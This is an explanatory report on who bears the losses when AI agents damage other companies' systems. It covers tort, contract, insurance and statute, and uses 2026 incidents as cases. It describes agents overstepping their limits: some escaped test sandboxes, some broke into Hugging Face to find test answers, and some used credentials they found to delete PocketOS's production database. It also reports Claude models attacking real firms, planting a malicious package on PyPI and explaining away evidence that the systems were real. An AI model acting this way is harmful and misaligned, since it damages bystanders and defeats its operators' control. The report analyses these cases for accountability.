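# Who pays when an AI agent causes losses across several companies

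## Who is involved when an agent causes loss, and how the money moves

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task by taking actions in other software, with little or no human approval of each step. Companies use agents to write code, answer customers, move data and make payments. When an agent causes damage, several companies are usually involved: one trained the underlying AI model, another deployed the agent, and a third supplied the servers. The victim may be able to make some of them pay under liability law. Contracts then shift the cost from one company to another, and insurers pay part of it.

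In the United States, the question of who pays is now close to the centre of AI policy. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, reported in October that the White House wants to rely on lawsuits rather than new rules to keep AI safe, while experts warn that US law may not cover rogue agents. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, expects the policy to lead to conflicts over who pays. By then, agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into outside organisations' systems, as Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) note in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*.

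### The companies

An accident at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses, shows how many companies can be involved in a single command. In April 2026, a coding agent was working on a test copy of PocketOS's systems when it ran into a problem with its login credentials. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the agent found a token (in effect a password for software) in an unrelated file and used it to delete the storage volume that held the live database at PocketOS's cloud provider. The company Cursor made the agent, which ran on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6.

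The *developer* is the company that trained the agent's AI model, in this case Anthropic. The *deployer* is the company that sets the agent to work, here PocketOS. A *hosting provider* operates the servers, cloud platform or registry (a public store of software packages) that the agent runs on or passes through. The *victim* is the person or company that suffers the loss. One company can hold two of these roles. PocketOS was both deployer and victim, and a developer that runs its own agents is also their deployer. Cursor falls between developer and deployer because it built a product around another company's model. A court could also find Cursor at fault, or the individual user who gave the agent its task.

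European law divides the roles a little differently. Under the EU AI Act, a "provider" develops an AI system and markets it, or puts it into service, under its own name. A "deployer" uses the system under its own authority, though a private person using AI at home does not count as one. *Whose Risks Count* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) uses these definitions to sort thousands of AI incidents and adds an "upstream provider", the firm that supplied the component that failed, such as a general-purpose model inside another company's product. A company that sells its own branded agent built on a rented model is therefore the provider under the Act, and the company that trained the model is upstream of it.

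Allmendinger and colleagues cite earlier research finding that the people harmed by AI incidents are often outsiders who never used the system. They add that the people affected bear the harm, while the companies behind the AI are the ones who can prevent it. This slightly oversimplifies a break-in, because the company broken into can patch its servers and keep backups, and it makes its own loss worse if it does neither. But it cannot test someone else's agent before release or switch it off mid-run.

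### The losses

Insurers and lawyers sort losses by who suffers them first. A *first-party loss* is a company's own cost, such as restoring data or lost trade. A *third-party loss* is what a company must pay others who have a claim against it. *Cyber Insurance*, a guide for businesses from the FTC, the US consumer-protection regulator, divides cover the same way. Its first-party list includes recovering lost data, income lost while business is interrupted, forensic investigators and notifying customers. Its third-party list includes settlements, damages and litigation costs.

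The same loss can be first-party for one company and third-party for another. If an agent wipes a retailer's order system, the lost sales are a first-party loss to the retailer. If the retailer then sues the deployer and wins, the damages for those lost sales are a third-party loss to the deployer. The distinction matters because a company may have insurance for only one kind of loss.

Much of the damage an agent does is *pure economic loss*, which is financial loss without injury to a person or damage to property. A day of missed sales is one example. Courts are more cautious about these claims than about claims for injury or property damage, so victims whose losses come mainly from downtime may find it harder to recover them.

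### The path of a loss

The victim bears a loss unless some rule shifts it to someone else. Common-law judges have long treated this as the default, which is why a victim can suffer a large, undisputed loss and recover nothing.

Tort law is the main way to shift losses between strangers. The New Jersey Courts define a tort as an act or failure to act that harms another and forms the basis of a lawsuit for damages. The usual tort for accidents is negligence. Nguyen and colleagues list five things a claimant in an American court generally has to show: the defendant had a duty of care, the defendant breached it, the breach in fact caused the harm, the breach and the harm were closely enough connected in law, and there was damage. Statutes against computer misuse may provide a separate ground for a claim.

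If the claim succeeds, the court must still decide how much each party bears. If the victim was partly at fault, for instance because it left a known security hole open, *comparative fault* reduces its damages by its share of the fault. Each wrongdoer may owe only its own share of the damages (*several liability*), or the victim may collect the full amount from any one of them (*joint and several liability*).

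One company can therefore end up paying for the others. It then has a claim for *contribution*, which the law textbook Open Casebook describes as a separate action against the other defendants for reimbursement. Under a typical statute, the Massachusetts Legislature's *Right of contribution; subrogation*, only a wrongdoer that has paid more than its share can recover, and it can recover only the excess. Contribution doesn't pay the victim anything more, because the victim has already been paid, and the claim is worth little if the other defendants are bankrupt.

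The contracts the companies signed long before the accident come next. An *indemnity* is a promise to cover another party's loss or liability, and according to the encyclopedia entry *Indemnity*, the duty to pay usually comes from a contract. A deployer might get an indemnity from a developer, or have to give one. A *liability cap* is a contractual limit on what one party can owe the other. Cloud companies also publish a *shared-responsibility model*, which divides security tasks between the provider and its customer, and each side will cite it after a breach.

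Nguyen and colleagues treat the split between developer and deployer as more a matter of contract law than of tort, because both are likely to be corporations that can bargain over the risk in advance or during a settlement. Their example is Microsoft, which ran its Bing chatbot on OpenAI's GPT-4. This reasoning fits two large firms with legal departments, but a start-up that clicks through a developer's standard terms gets whatever split the developer's lawyers wrote. In either case, the contract generally binds only those who signed it, so a third party whose systems the agent damaged can sue regardless of any liability cap in the contract. The developer and deployer then argue about the cap between themselves.

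Insurers bear another part of the loss. The insured company first pays a fixed amount, the *retention*, and the insurer pays the rest up to the policy's limit. An *exclusion* is a policy term that removes a kind of loss from cover. Many policies don't mention AI, and if such a policy neither grants nor excludes the risk, any cover it gives is *silent cover*. Rosanes (2026), in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*, warns that disputes may already be forming over conventional policies, which weren't designed for agents. Insurers worry most about *accumulation*, many insured losses from one cause, such as a flaw in a model that thousands of deployers use.

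An insurer that has paid a claim can try to recover the money from whoever caused the loss, a right called *subrogation*. FindLaw's *Subrogation* describes the insurer as taking over the insured's own right to sue the wrongdoer. If the victim's insurer pays for a ruined database, for example, it can bring the negligence claim that the victim would have brought. The developer, the deployer and the host could then face liability for the loss again, possibly years later.

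The order given here is the legal order, and the money may move in a different one. A victim with good insurance may be paid long before a court rules on fault. Any loss that no defendant, contract or insurer covers stays with the company that holds it at that point. An uninsured victim facing a defendant without assets therefore bears nearly all of its loss.

### What agents change

None of these mechanisms is new, and companies have used all of them for ordinary software failures. Agents strain them in two ways.

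Agents differ from ordinary software partly in their reach. When accounting software fails, it mostly hurts the customers who bought it, and they have a contract with the seller. An agent can act on any system it can connect to, and *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) notes that standard connectors now let a single agent work across dozens of services in one session. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* describes a small case from Australia, in which a user wanted a place in a full fitness class and the user's agent allegedly broke into the gym's booking software and took another customer's place. Neither the gym nor the displaced customer necessarily had a contract with the company behind the agent, and a victim without one has to rely on tort or statute. Axios also describes a harder commercial case, in which a business builds an agent on an openly downloadable model and runs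 it in a rented cloud, and the agent harms another company. The model's developer may not even know that the deployer exists.

The other difficulty is that nobody chose the harmful act. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's media and technology regulator, IMDA, sets out a scale of human involvement. At one end a person directs and approves every step, and at the other the agent runs on its own and people may audit its actions afterwards. The more a deployer lets the agent run on its own, the less likely it is that a person saw the damaging command before it took effect.

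According to Yao, an agent splits a user's instruction into smaller goals, picks tools, checks the results and may then rewrite the goals. In a case the *New York Times* reported in March 2026, Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. Overnight the agent agreed to a corporate sponsorship of 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. Heyneman had authorised outreach but never saw the sponsorship before the agent committed to it. He ended up paying nearly 4,000 euros to attend.

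This is hard for tort law because, according to *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (2026), liability for AI has rested on how far the user controlled the output and how far the developer could foresee the uses and harms. When a chatbot drafts a faulty contract, the user reads the draft and chooses to rely on it. With an agent, both the user's control and the developer's foresight weaken. To connect a breach to a harm, tort law normally requires that the harm be foreseeable. Yao argues that if neither user nor developer could foresee the specific route to the damage, foreseeability becomes a fiction that courts apply after the fact. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, has argued that courts can ask about foreseeability more generally, since this class of failure is foreseeable even where the particular failure was not. Yao grants that this helps to establish a duty of care but objects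 that it leaves open how to split the fault between several parties. The objection seems right, because the developer and the deployer could equally foresee that agents sometimes do damage.

An AI system cannot be a defendant or compensate anyone. Li, in *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents*, an actuary's survey of the field, states that AI agents are not legal persons in any jurisdiction and that the law attributes their acts to their owners. Even so, in an experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, 36% of 199 mock jurors assigned some of the fault to the AI system when they had the option. Yao explains that under AB 316, a California statute, a company that built, changed or used an AI system cannot defend itself simply by arguing that the system acted on its own. The statute does not settle each company's share of the liability, and "owner" is a vague word when one company owns the model,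 another the product and a third the machines.

Fault may also be hard to prove. Yao would have courts rely mainly on the log of the interaction between user and agent to find where the agent went beyond its authorised task, but Li found that in reported incidents the audit trail was thin and the agents' behaviour hard to reconstruct. Poor records may matter less than this suggests, because a court can infer fault from the circumstances, Lior told Axios, as it could if a self-driving car ran a red light. But such an inference works best with a single obvious defendant, and a victim that can prove an agent did the damage may still be unable to prove whose mistake let it happen.

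### An invented incident

The following incident and its figures are invented. A deployer runs an agent that uses a developer's model and a hosting provider's cloud. The agent reaches the systems of a fourth company, which has no relationship with the other three, and corrupts them. Nobody at any of the companies ordered or approved the action that caused the damage.

The victim loses $20 million. Of this, $12 million is trade lost while its systems are down, $5 million is the cost of restoring them, and $3 million is what the victim owes its own customers because of the failure. A court finds all four companies at fault:

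| Company | Part in the incident | Share of fault |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Trained the model on which the agent runs | 30% |
| Deployer | Set the agent to work | 40% |
| Hosting provider | Supplied the cloud on which the agent ran | 10% |
| Victim | Owned the corrupted systems | 20% |

The deployer has $3 million of its own to pay with. The victim has no contract with the developer, the deployer or the hosting provider.

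## The agent break-ins of 2026 and who bore the losses

Unlike the invented incident, the real incidents of 2026 so far have no exact loss figures and no court ruling on fault. The companies involved have published a lot about who did what and when, but very little about what it cost them.

Most of the incidents began in security testing, when AI models reached systems outside their tests. The best-documented cases involve OpenAI and Anthropic. Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests, as CNN reported in August and the Indian Express in September. The deletion at PocketOS happened during ordinary commercial work.

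### OpenAI and Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a platform where people share AI models and datasets. In July, while OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, the models, running as agents, broke into Hugging Face's production systems (the live systems that serve its users) to look for the test's answers. On July 21, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models were responsible. OpenAI had trained the models, set the agents to work and run them on its own research infrastructure, so it was the developer, deployer and host.

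An outside supplier, JFrog, was also involved. It makes Artifactory, a program that fetches and stores software packages. OpenAI ran its own copy so that agents could install packages without open internet access, and the agents got out through a previously unknown flaw in the program.

The agents then used four accounts on four other services, with login details that anyone could find online. They used one account to relay the attack and another to store data, and only read the other two. The relay appears to have been an application that a customer of the cloud company Modal had left open without a login. Hugging Face later clarified that the agents had entered only the customer's application and never compromised Modal's own infrastructure, though Modal had at first looked like a second victim (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*).

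Most of the timeline comes from the technical report that OpenAI published in August:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 26 | Agents in training reach the internet through Artifactory. Around this time an internal OpenAI team sees some forbidden internet access. |
| June 27 | A monitoring alert leads OpenAI's responders to the hacking test. On-call staff advise that the run need not stop. |
| July 4–5 | Agents overload Artifactory. Responders find that someone has taken administrator control of it, and they take it offline. |
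| July 6–7 | OpenAI reports a flaw to JFrog, blocks the weak points it knows of and restarts its hacking tests. |
| July 8 | Agents reach the internet again, through a different flaw. |
| July 11–13 | Agents compromise parts of Hugging Face's production systems. |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces that an unknown party's AI agents broke in. |
| July 17 | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data is safe. |
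| July 19–20 | An alert about other agent activity leads OpenAI to the connection. It tells Hugging Face. |

Hugging Face noticed the break-in before OpenAI did, but for several days it could not tell whose agents were responsible. A victim in that position has nobody to sue. OpenAI had good records and came forward within a week of Hugging Face's announcement. A small deployer with few logs might never have realized that its agents were responsible.

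Hugging Face's known losses are typical of a break-in. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the intruder reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but the company found no tampering with public models or datasets. Hugging Face rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials, hired outside forensic specialists and went to the police. These costs are first-party losses. According to OpenAI's report, the agents also downloaded four private code repositories and a private file from a Hugging Face user's account. If that user had a valid claim against Hugging Face, part of the incident would become a third-party loss.

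The damage could easily have been worse. Forlini quotes Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who helped write its technical account, as saying that the agent sent every destructive command to the company's cloud systems in a mode that only simulates the result.

OpenAI also had costs. It rebuilt part of its research infrastructure, withdrew the research model that had done most of the damage and hired the security company CrowdStrike. It also paused training of its latest models for two weeks, according to Insurance Business' *OpenAI's rogue AI agents expose a gap in cyber coverage*. The pause may have cost OpenAI more than the clean-up cost Hugging Face, though neither company has published a figure.

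If the case went to court, OpenAI's conduct between late May and July 8 would probably get the most attention. The June 27 decision to let the run continue looks bad in hindsight, and OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. In its defence, OpenAI can say that the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet see how significant the agents' behaviour was, that it blocked the weak points it had found, and that the agents got out on July 8 through a flaw nobody knew about.

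The second argument is weaker than it sounds. By July 7, OpenAI's responders knew that agents in this same test had been able to attack other systems through Artifactory, and that someone had taken control of it. A reasonable company might have kept the test closed until it had another barrier in place, because another escape attempt was foreseeable even though the exact flaw was not.

A claimant could also criticise the design of the test. OpenAI found that 198 of the test's 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. The test's creators had already said that some tasks might be impossible. OpenAI had also switched off safeguards that it uses in its products. In later experiments, models running with a commercial product's instructions and software were in some cases over a hundred times less likely to attack outside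 infrastructure. A claimant would say this proves that an effective precaution existed. OpenAI would answer that the test was meant to measure what the models could do without safeguards, which is a legitimate purpose. But running the test without them made the barrier around it more important, since little else restrained the agents.

The case against the other companies is weaker. JFrog sold software with serious flaws, but the flaws were unknown, and a claimant alleging negligence would have to show that reasonable testing would have found them. JFrog also had no control over OpenAI's copy and could not see what the agents were doing with it. Modal's customer left an application open to anyone. Several account holders let their login details become public, but they could hardly have predicted the much larger failure to which their mistakes contributed.

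A court could reduce any damages awarded to Hugging Face to reflect its own share of the fault. Its systems could run code hidden in a dataset that a user uploaded, and credentials on one machine gave access to others. The intrusion spread over a weekend, and Hugging Face afterwards improved its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day. In arguing over Hugging Face's share of the fault, OpenAI's lawyers would want to know how long alerts took to reach a responder before that change.

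### Anthropic and Irregular

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search the records of its own hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, reports that a review of 141,006 test runs found three incidents in which Claude models had entered real organisations' systems. In September, Anthropic reported a fourth incident, which had occurred in January.

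Anthropic was the developer and deployer in all four. Irregular, a firm that builds security tests for AI models, supplied the test environments. The instructions stated that Claude was in a simulation and had no internet access, but the machines had access. Anthropic attributes this to a misunderstanding with Irregular and writes that neither company knew of the mistake until its review in July.

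The most serious harm in the July account fell on an uninvolved company whose website had the same name as a target Irregular had invented for the test. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company, took credentials and entered a database with several hundred rows of production data. According to the September account, the model also downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

In another test, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. PyPI's security systems removed it after about an hour, but by then 15 real systems had downloaded and run it. One was a scanner at a security company that routinely installs new packages to check them for malware. The package sent the company's credentials to the model, which used them to enter the company's database. Before the package ran there, the model had not targeted the company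 or even identified it.

In the third incident, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real. In the January incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third parties' systems after it was unable to abort its task.

None of the victims is known to have noticed the break-ins. Anthropic began its review on July 23, stopped all its hacking tests that day and had identified the first three incidents by July 24. It notified Irregular and the three organisations on July 27. It could reach only two of the organisations at first, and neither had detected anything. By September it had notified everyone affected, but the victims of the January incident had gone about seven months without knowing. A company can't limit a loss it hasn't discovered, and logs may disappear in that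 time.

Anthropic has acknowledged that it could have checked for internet access before the tests began, watched the runs as they happened and reviewed the records more thoroughly, and that it never told the models which systems were off limits. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company admits that it relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It generally reviewed only a sample of the records afterwards.

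Irregular built the environment with the open connection and picked a target name that belonged to a real company. How a court would divide the fault depends on what each company had promised to check, which can't be determined from the public accounts. Anthropic writes that it is approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone", which it attributes to an engineering culture that avoids assigning blame. A claimant would quote that statement, but it isn't an admission of legal liability.

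Anthropic also changed its explanation of the incidents, which could affect its share of the losses. In July it considered them closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models. In September it concluded that the models had explained away evidence that they were on the real internet and had pursued their tasks recklessly. When researchers altered the record of the Mythos 5 incident to make it clearer that the systems were real, the model still attacked, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

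The July explanation focuses on the environment, for which Irregular shares responsibility. The September explanation focuses more on the models, which Anthropic alone trained. Anthropic had described milder forms of both behaviours in the safety reports it publishes with its models, so it would struggle to argue that it could not have foreseen them. But it still believes that proper isolation from the internet would have prevented all four incidents. If so, the open connection and the models' behaviour were both causes, and Irregular could still be liable.

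The victims' security was weak in places. According to Anthropic, the models in the first three incidents needed only basic methods, such as exploiting weak passwords. Anthropic also believes that the security company's scanner treated packages from PyPI as safe to install, which is strange for a malware scanner. But Anthropic has an obvious interest in making these points, and it has not named the victims, so their accounts are missing.

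In a separate incident, the deployer was the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. On August 4, it reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, so a misunderstanding was not to blame. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler warns against treating the OpenAI, Anthropic and institute incidents as one kind of failure, because different controls failed in each. It adds that all three happened in tests with reduced safeguards or unusually permissive conditions, so they are limited evidence of how often agents cause damage in ordinary commercial use.

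### PocketOS

The PocketOS accident happened in ordinary use, when an AI agent deleted the company's production data. The AI Incident Database dates it to April 24. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, by PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, is the fullest account. The deletion took nine seconds and also destroyed the backups, because the cloud provider, Railway, stored them in the same volume as the data. The newest copy that PocketOS could restore was three months old.

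Crane alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes. More than 30 hours later, Railway still could not tell Crane whether it could recover the data. By then it was the weekend, and customers were arriving at car rental offices that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the rental companies reconstruct reservations from payment records, calendars and emails. Some newer customers were missing from the restored database, but the payment system kept billing them.

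PocketOS chose to use the agent, so unlike Hugging Face, it can't present itself as an innocent outsider. But it was a customer of both Cursor and Railway and may have claims under its contracts with them. The rental companies were PocketOS's customers, and any compensation it owed them would be a third-party loss on top of its own losses.

Each company in the chain made choices that a court could call careless:

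- PocketOS left a powerful token in a file that the agent could read, and it had no recent backup outside Railway. Crane replies that PocketOS created the token to manage domain names, and that Railway never warned it that the same token could delete data.
- Cursor advertised guardrails against destructive commands, but they did not stop this one. Crane cites earlier complaints, including a failure in December 2025 that a Cursor employee publicly acknowledged as a critical bug.
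- Railway let one request delete live data without any confirmation. Its tokens had no limits on what they could do, and its backups could not survive the deletion of the volume. Railway's documentation did disclose this last point, which would help its defence.
- Anthropic trained a model that guessed what a destructive command would do. Both Cursor's instructions and PocketOS's own project rules were supposed to prevent this.

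Crane considers Railway's failures arguably worse than Cursor's. He is a party to the dispute and had already contacted lawyers when he wrote, but some of what happened next supports him. Tom's Hardware reports that Railway's dashboard already allowed 48 hours to undo a deletion, while deletions through the channel the agent used took effect immediately. Railway has since added the same delay to that channel. American courts generally do not accept a later repair as proof of earlier negligence, but Railway had already thought of this precaution and built it into the dashboard.

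Crane also asked the agent why it had deleted the data, and it produced a list of the rules it had broken, which he calls a confession. That list is weaker evidence than the logs and the written rules, because a model's explanation after the event is newly generated text and may not reflect what caused the action.

In a November incident, the AI agents came from Railway. *Railway Engineer Admits Running AI Agents Against Rival Cloud Platform* (Waqas, 2026) reports that one of the company's engineers admitted testing them on Primcloud, a rival cloud platform. Primcloud's founder says that the agents looked for customer secrets and scanned its network, but no data was lost. Fault is much easier to assign here because a person chose the target.

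### Costs and payments so far

The losses from the 2026 agent break-ins were probably small compared with those from a major cyberattack, but too little information is public to estimate them. On August 27, Carrier Management (2026) carried a Reuters report that the OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta incidents had caused no reported damage. This was true only in a narrow sense, because Hugging Face had already described rebuilding machines and hiring specialists, which costs money even if nobody publishes the amount. Anthropic did not disclose until September that one of its models had deleted a victim's records.

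The only large figure is the $100 million worth of computing power that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, requested from OpenAI in July, and it does not measure losses. Constantin (2026), in *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI*, explains that the computing power would help Hugging Face's community build cyber defences. Delangue also asked for the full records of what the agents had done. OpenAI had agreed to neither request by July 27. Delangue was not suing, according to TechSpot's *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* (2026), and the two companies do not appear to have announced a payment or settlement since.

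OpenAI helped Hugging Face in kind by contributing to its investigation and giving it access to a programme that lets security teams use OpenAI's models for defence. This help has some value, but it also serves OpenAI's interest in keeping Hugging Face cooperative. A public-interest law group, rather than Hugging Face, sued OpenAI in September.

Anthropic wrote in July that it had reached two organisations and was working with them to repair the damage, but it did not say whether that included money. A private settlement is possible in any of these cases, especially where the victim remains anonymous, and might never become public.

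PocketOS received the most valuable help when Railway eventually recovered its data. The recovery reduced the loss without anyone having to establish fault, but came too late to help the rental companies that Saturday. Their most direct claim for compensation for that day's work is against PocketOS, which is itself a small business.

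## The legal grounds on which a victim can claim

The car rental companies had a contract with PocketOS. In the United States, a victim without a contract can plead several tort and statutory claims together. These claims differ mainly in what the victim must prove about the people behind the agent. Negligence requires carelessness, computer-misuse statutes require knowledge or intent, and strict liability requires none of these. No court appears to have ruled yet on a damages claim by a company whose systems a runaway agent broke into, so lawyers have to argue from older cases.

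### Negligence

Victims can usually establish a duty of care when an agent injures someone or destroys property. California's Civil Code makes everyone responsible for harm caused by a lack of ordinary care, and the state's courts make exceptions only for clear policy reasons. A company that runs an agent with internet access creates a risk to strangers and generally has to take reasonable care to limit it.

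Foreseeability became easier to prove during 2026. Before the summer, a developer could have argued that an agent escaping from a test and breaking into a real company was only a theoretical risk. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable", on the grounds that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state has not yet proved this, and some of those incidents may have been minor. But each published incident makes it harder for OpenAI and other companies that run similar agents to argue that the next one was unforeseeable.

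To prove breach, the claimant must show that the defendant did less than a reasonable company would have done. Judge Learned Hand expressed this test as an inequality in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A defendant is negligent for omitting a precaution if B < P × L, where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of an accident without it and L is the size of the loss.

Suppose that checking a test machine for an internet connection costs $10,000, and that skipping the check leaves a 1% chance of a $5 million loss. The expected loss is $50,000, so a reasonable company would make the check. Courts rarely do this arithmetic, and nobody can reliably estimate the probability that an agent will cause a loss. But the comparison explains why it is so damaging to a defendant to have skipped an inexpensive precaution. Anthropic has acknowledged that it could have checked for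 internet access before its tests.

Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that negligence law can push AI companies towards stronger testing and controls, as it has in computer security. Axios notes that it is harder to prove a company breached its duty of care while the norms of reasonable AI safety are still emerging. But following common practice is not a complete defence. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Learned Hand's court held the owners of two tugs liable for cargo lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, even though most tug owners did not supply radios. The court treated common practice as evidence of reasonable care, but said a whole industry could be careless.

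For many companies, the biggest obstacle is that their losses are purely economic. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement* of torts, an influential summary of US case law, there is no general duty to avoid accidentally causing someone else purely economic loss. The California Supreme Court took this approach in *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019). A leak at a gas storage site had driven thousands of people from their homes for months, and local businesses lost customers. The court refused to let the businesses recover their lost income in negligence, partly because such losses spread through an economy without an obvious limit.

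If an agent took down a payment service, every shop that could not accept cards that day would lose sales, and most would probably recover nothing in negligence. The payment service itself would have a better claim. It could argue that the agent had damaged its property and that the lost trade followed from that damage, so its loss was not purely economic. This argument is strongest if the agent ruins equipment. If the agent only corrupts data, the service must persuade the court that data is property, and American courts have disagreed about that.

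California also makes an exception where the defendant and the claimant have a special relationship. In *J'Aire v. Gregory* (1979), a contractor was late in renovating the building where a restaurant rented space. The restaurant could sue for lost profits even though its landlord had hired the contractor, because the work was meant to affect that particular tenant. A company might use this exception if its supplier had hired someone else to run an agent that handled the company's orders. The exception would not help a company that was affected by the agent only by chance.

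### Vicarious liability

An employer must pay for torts that its employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer was careful. If courts treated AI agents like employees, the victim would not have to find the human mistake that let the agent cause damage.

Vicarious liability does not fit software as it stands. It requires an employee who has committed a tort, and an AI system cannot commit one because it is not a legal person. The American Law Institute's *Restatement* of agency law classes computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. In a 2024 Canadian case, Air Canada argued that the chatbot on its website was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and held the airline liable for the chatbot's wrong advice about fares. But it based that liability on a form of negligence, because the airline had not taken reasonable care to ensure that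 the chatbot was accurate.

In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), Yale law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argue instead that, because AI systems lack intentions, the law should judge their behaviour by objective standards. They would hold the people and companies that design and deploy these systems responsible, and a company would not owe a lower duty of care just because it had replaced a human with software. On this view, OpenAI should not be held to a lower standard just because an AI model, rather than a human tester, broke into Hugging Face to find the answers to a test.

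Courts can interpret the course of work broadly, which could defeat an argument by OpenAI that such a tester would have been acting outside the job. In *Ira S. Bushey & Sons v. United States* (1968), a Coast Guard sailor returned drunk to a ship in dry dock and opened valves that flooded the dock. The government had to pay because the court considered this kind of misconduct a characteristic risk of running ships. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were closer to their assigned work than the sailor was, since they were trying to solve the test OpenAI had set them.

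The approach is simplest when the developer and deployer are the same company, as in the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents. When they are different, a court has to decide whose "employee" the agent was. Courts already face this problem when one firm lends a worker to another, and they mainly ask which firm controlled the work. Under that test, the agent would usually count as the deployer's employee, because the deployer chooses its task and permissions. This could be unfair to a careful deployer if the fault lay in how the developer trained the model.

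### Strict liability for dangerous activities

For a few activities, such as blasting, a company is liable for the harm it causes no matter how careful it was. The *Restatement* of torts limits this rule to uncommon activities that create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care.

Calo told Axios that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law, at least if they see AI as socially useful. The *Restatement*'s test supports this prediction because companies now commonly use agents and most of the harm from the 2026 break-ins was not physical. Claimants would also struggle to show that reasonable care is not enough. Anthropic believes that proper isolation from the internet would have prevented all four of its incidents. If so, companies can make such tests much safer by taking care, and negligence law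 already covers companies that don't.

A claim limited to hacking tests with safeguards switched off would be stronger, because only a few organisations run them. Repeated escapes from companies that had taken serious precautions would strengthen it further. OpenAI's agents escaped again on July 8, just after its staff had blocked every weak point they knew about. But a claimant would still need to show physical harm, and a court might also see these tests as socially useful, since they reveal what a model can do before release.

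Florida sued OpenAI on June 1 for both negligence and strict liability (PPC Land, 2026). The suit is about ChatGPT, so it may not resolve much about liability for agents that break into other companies.

### Product liability

A company that sells a defective product is liable for injuries and property damage that the defect causes. Bystanders can claim too. In principle the claimant does not have to prove carelessness, but the difference from negligence can be small when the complaint is about a product's design, because many American courts ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have avoided the harm.

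Courts have not settled whether an AI model is a product. The traditional definition covers tangible goods, so a developer can argue that a model running on its own servers is a service. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims against the chatbot company Character.AI to proceed over a teenager's suicide. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas it expressed.

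Even if models are products, product liability fits most of the 2026 break-ins badly because it applies to companies that put a product on the market, and OpenAI and Anthropic were using the models in their own tests. The model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was an unreleased OpenAI research prototype. PocketOS has a better argument, since Cursor sold it an agent whose advertised guardrails failed. But its losses were mainly lost data and disrupted business, and American courts usually leave a commercial buyer's economic losses to contract law.

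The European Union's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) defines software as a product. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after December 9, 2026, so older agents generally remain under the previous rules. The maker of an agent can be liable under the directive, as can the developer of a defective model inside it. A deployer that only uses the agent is not a manufacturer, but it can become one by substantially modifying the agent and then putting it into service.

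A company that suffers a loss cannot claim under the directive. Article 5 gives the right to compensation to natural persons, meaning human beings. Article 6 covers only death and injury, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. It excludes property used exclusively for professional purposes and any data used for professional purposes. According to the directive's preamble, pure economic loss should not by itself trigger liability.

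If an agent wipes the servers of a photo-storage company, the company cannot claim under the directive for its ruined systems or lost business, but a customer whose family photographs were destroyed might be able to. A self-employed photographer could not claim for lost client files, despite being a natural person.

Companies in Europe have to rely on other national law, which varies. French law allows compensation for any kind of damage caused by fault. Germany's main tort provision protects specific interests, such as property, and generally does not cover pure economic loss. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to make fault-based claims over AI easier but withdrew it in 2025.

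### Computer-misuse statutes

The main US law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), also allows some victims to sue. Its main advantage over negligence is that it covers economic loss. Under the statute, loss includes the cost of responding to an intrusion, assessing the damage and restoring data, and revenue lost because of an interruption in service.

In a typical commercial case, the claimant must show losses of at least $5,000 within one year. A company that has to hire forensic specialists will usually reach that amount quickly. The claimant must sue within two years of the act or of discovering the damage, so Hugging Face has until about July 2028.

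The harder part is proving what the defendant knew or intended. Four provisions are the most relevant to agents:

| CFAA provision | What the defendant must have done | What must have resulted |
|---|---|---|
| Section 1030(a)(2) | Intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation | The defendant obtained information |
| Section 1030(a)(5)(A) | Knowingly caused the transmission of code or a command | Damage that the defendant intended |
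| Section 1030(a)(5)(B) | Intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation | Damage that the defendant caused recklessly |
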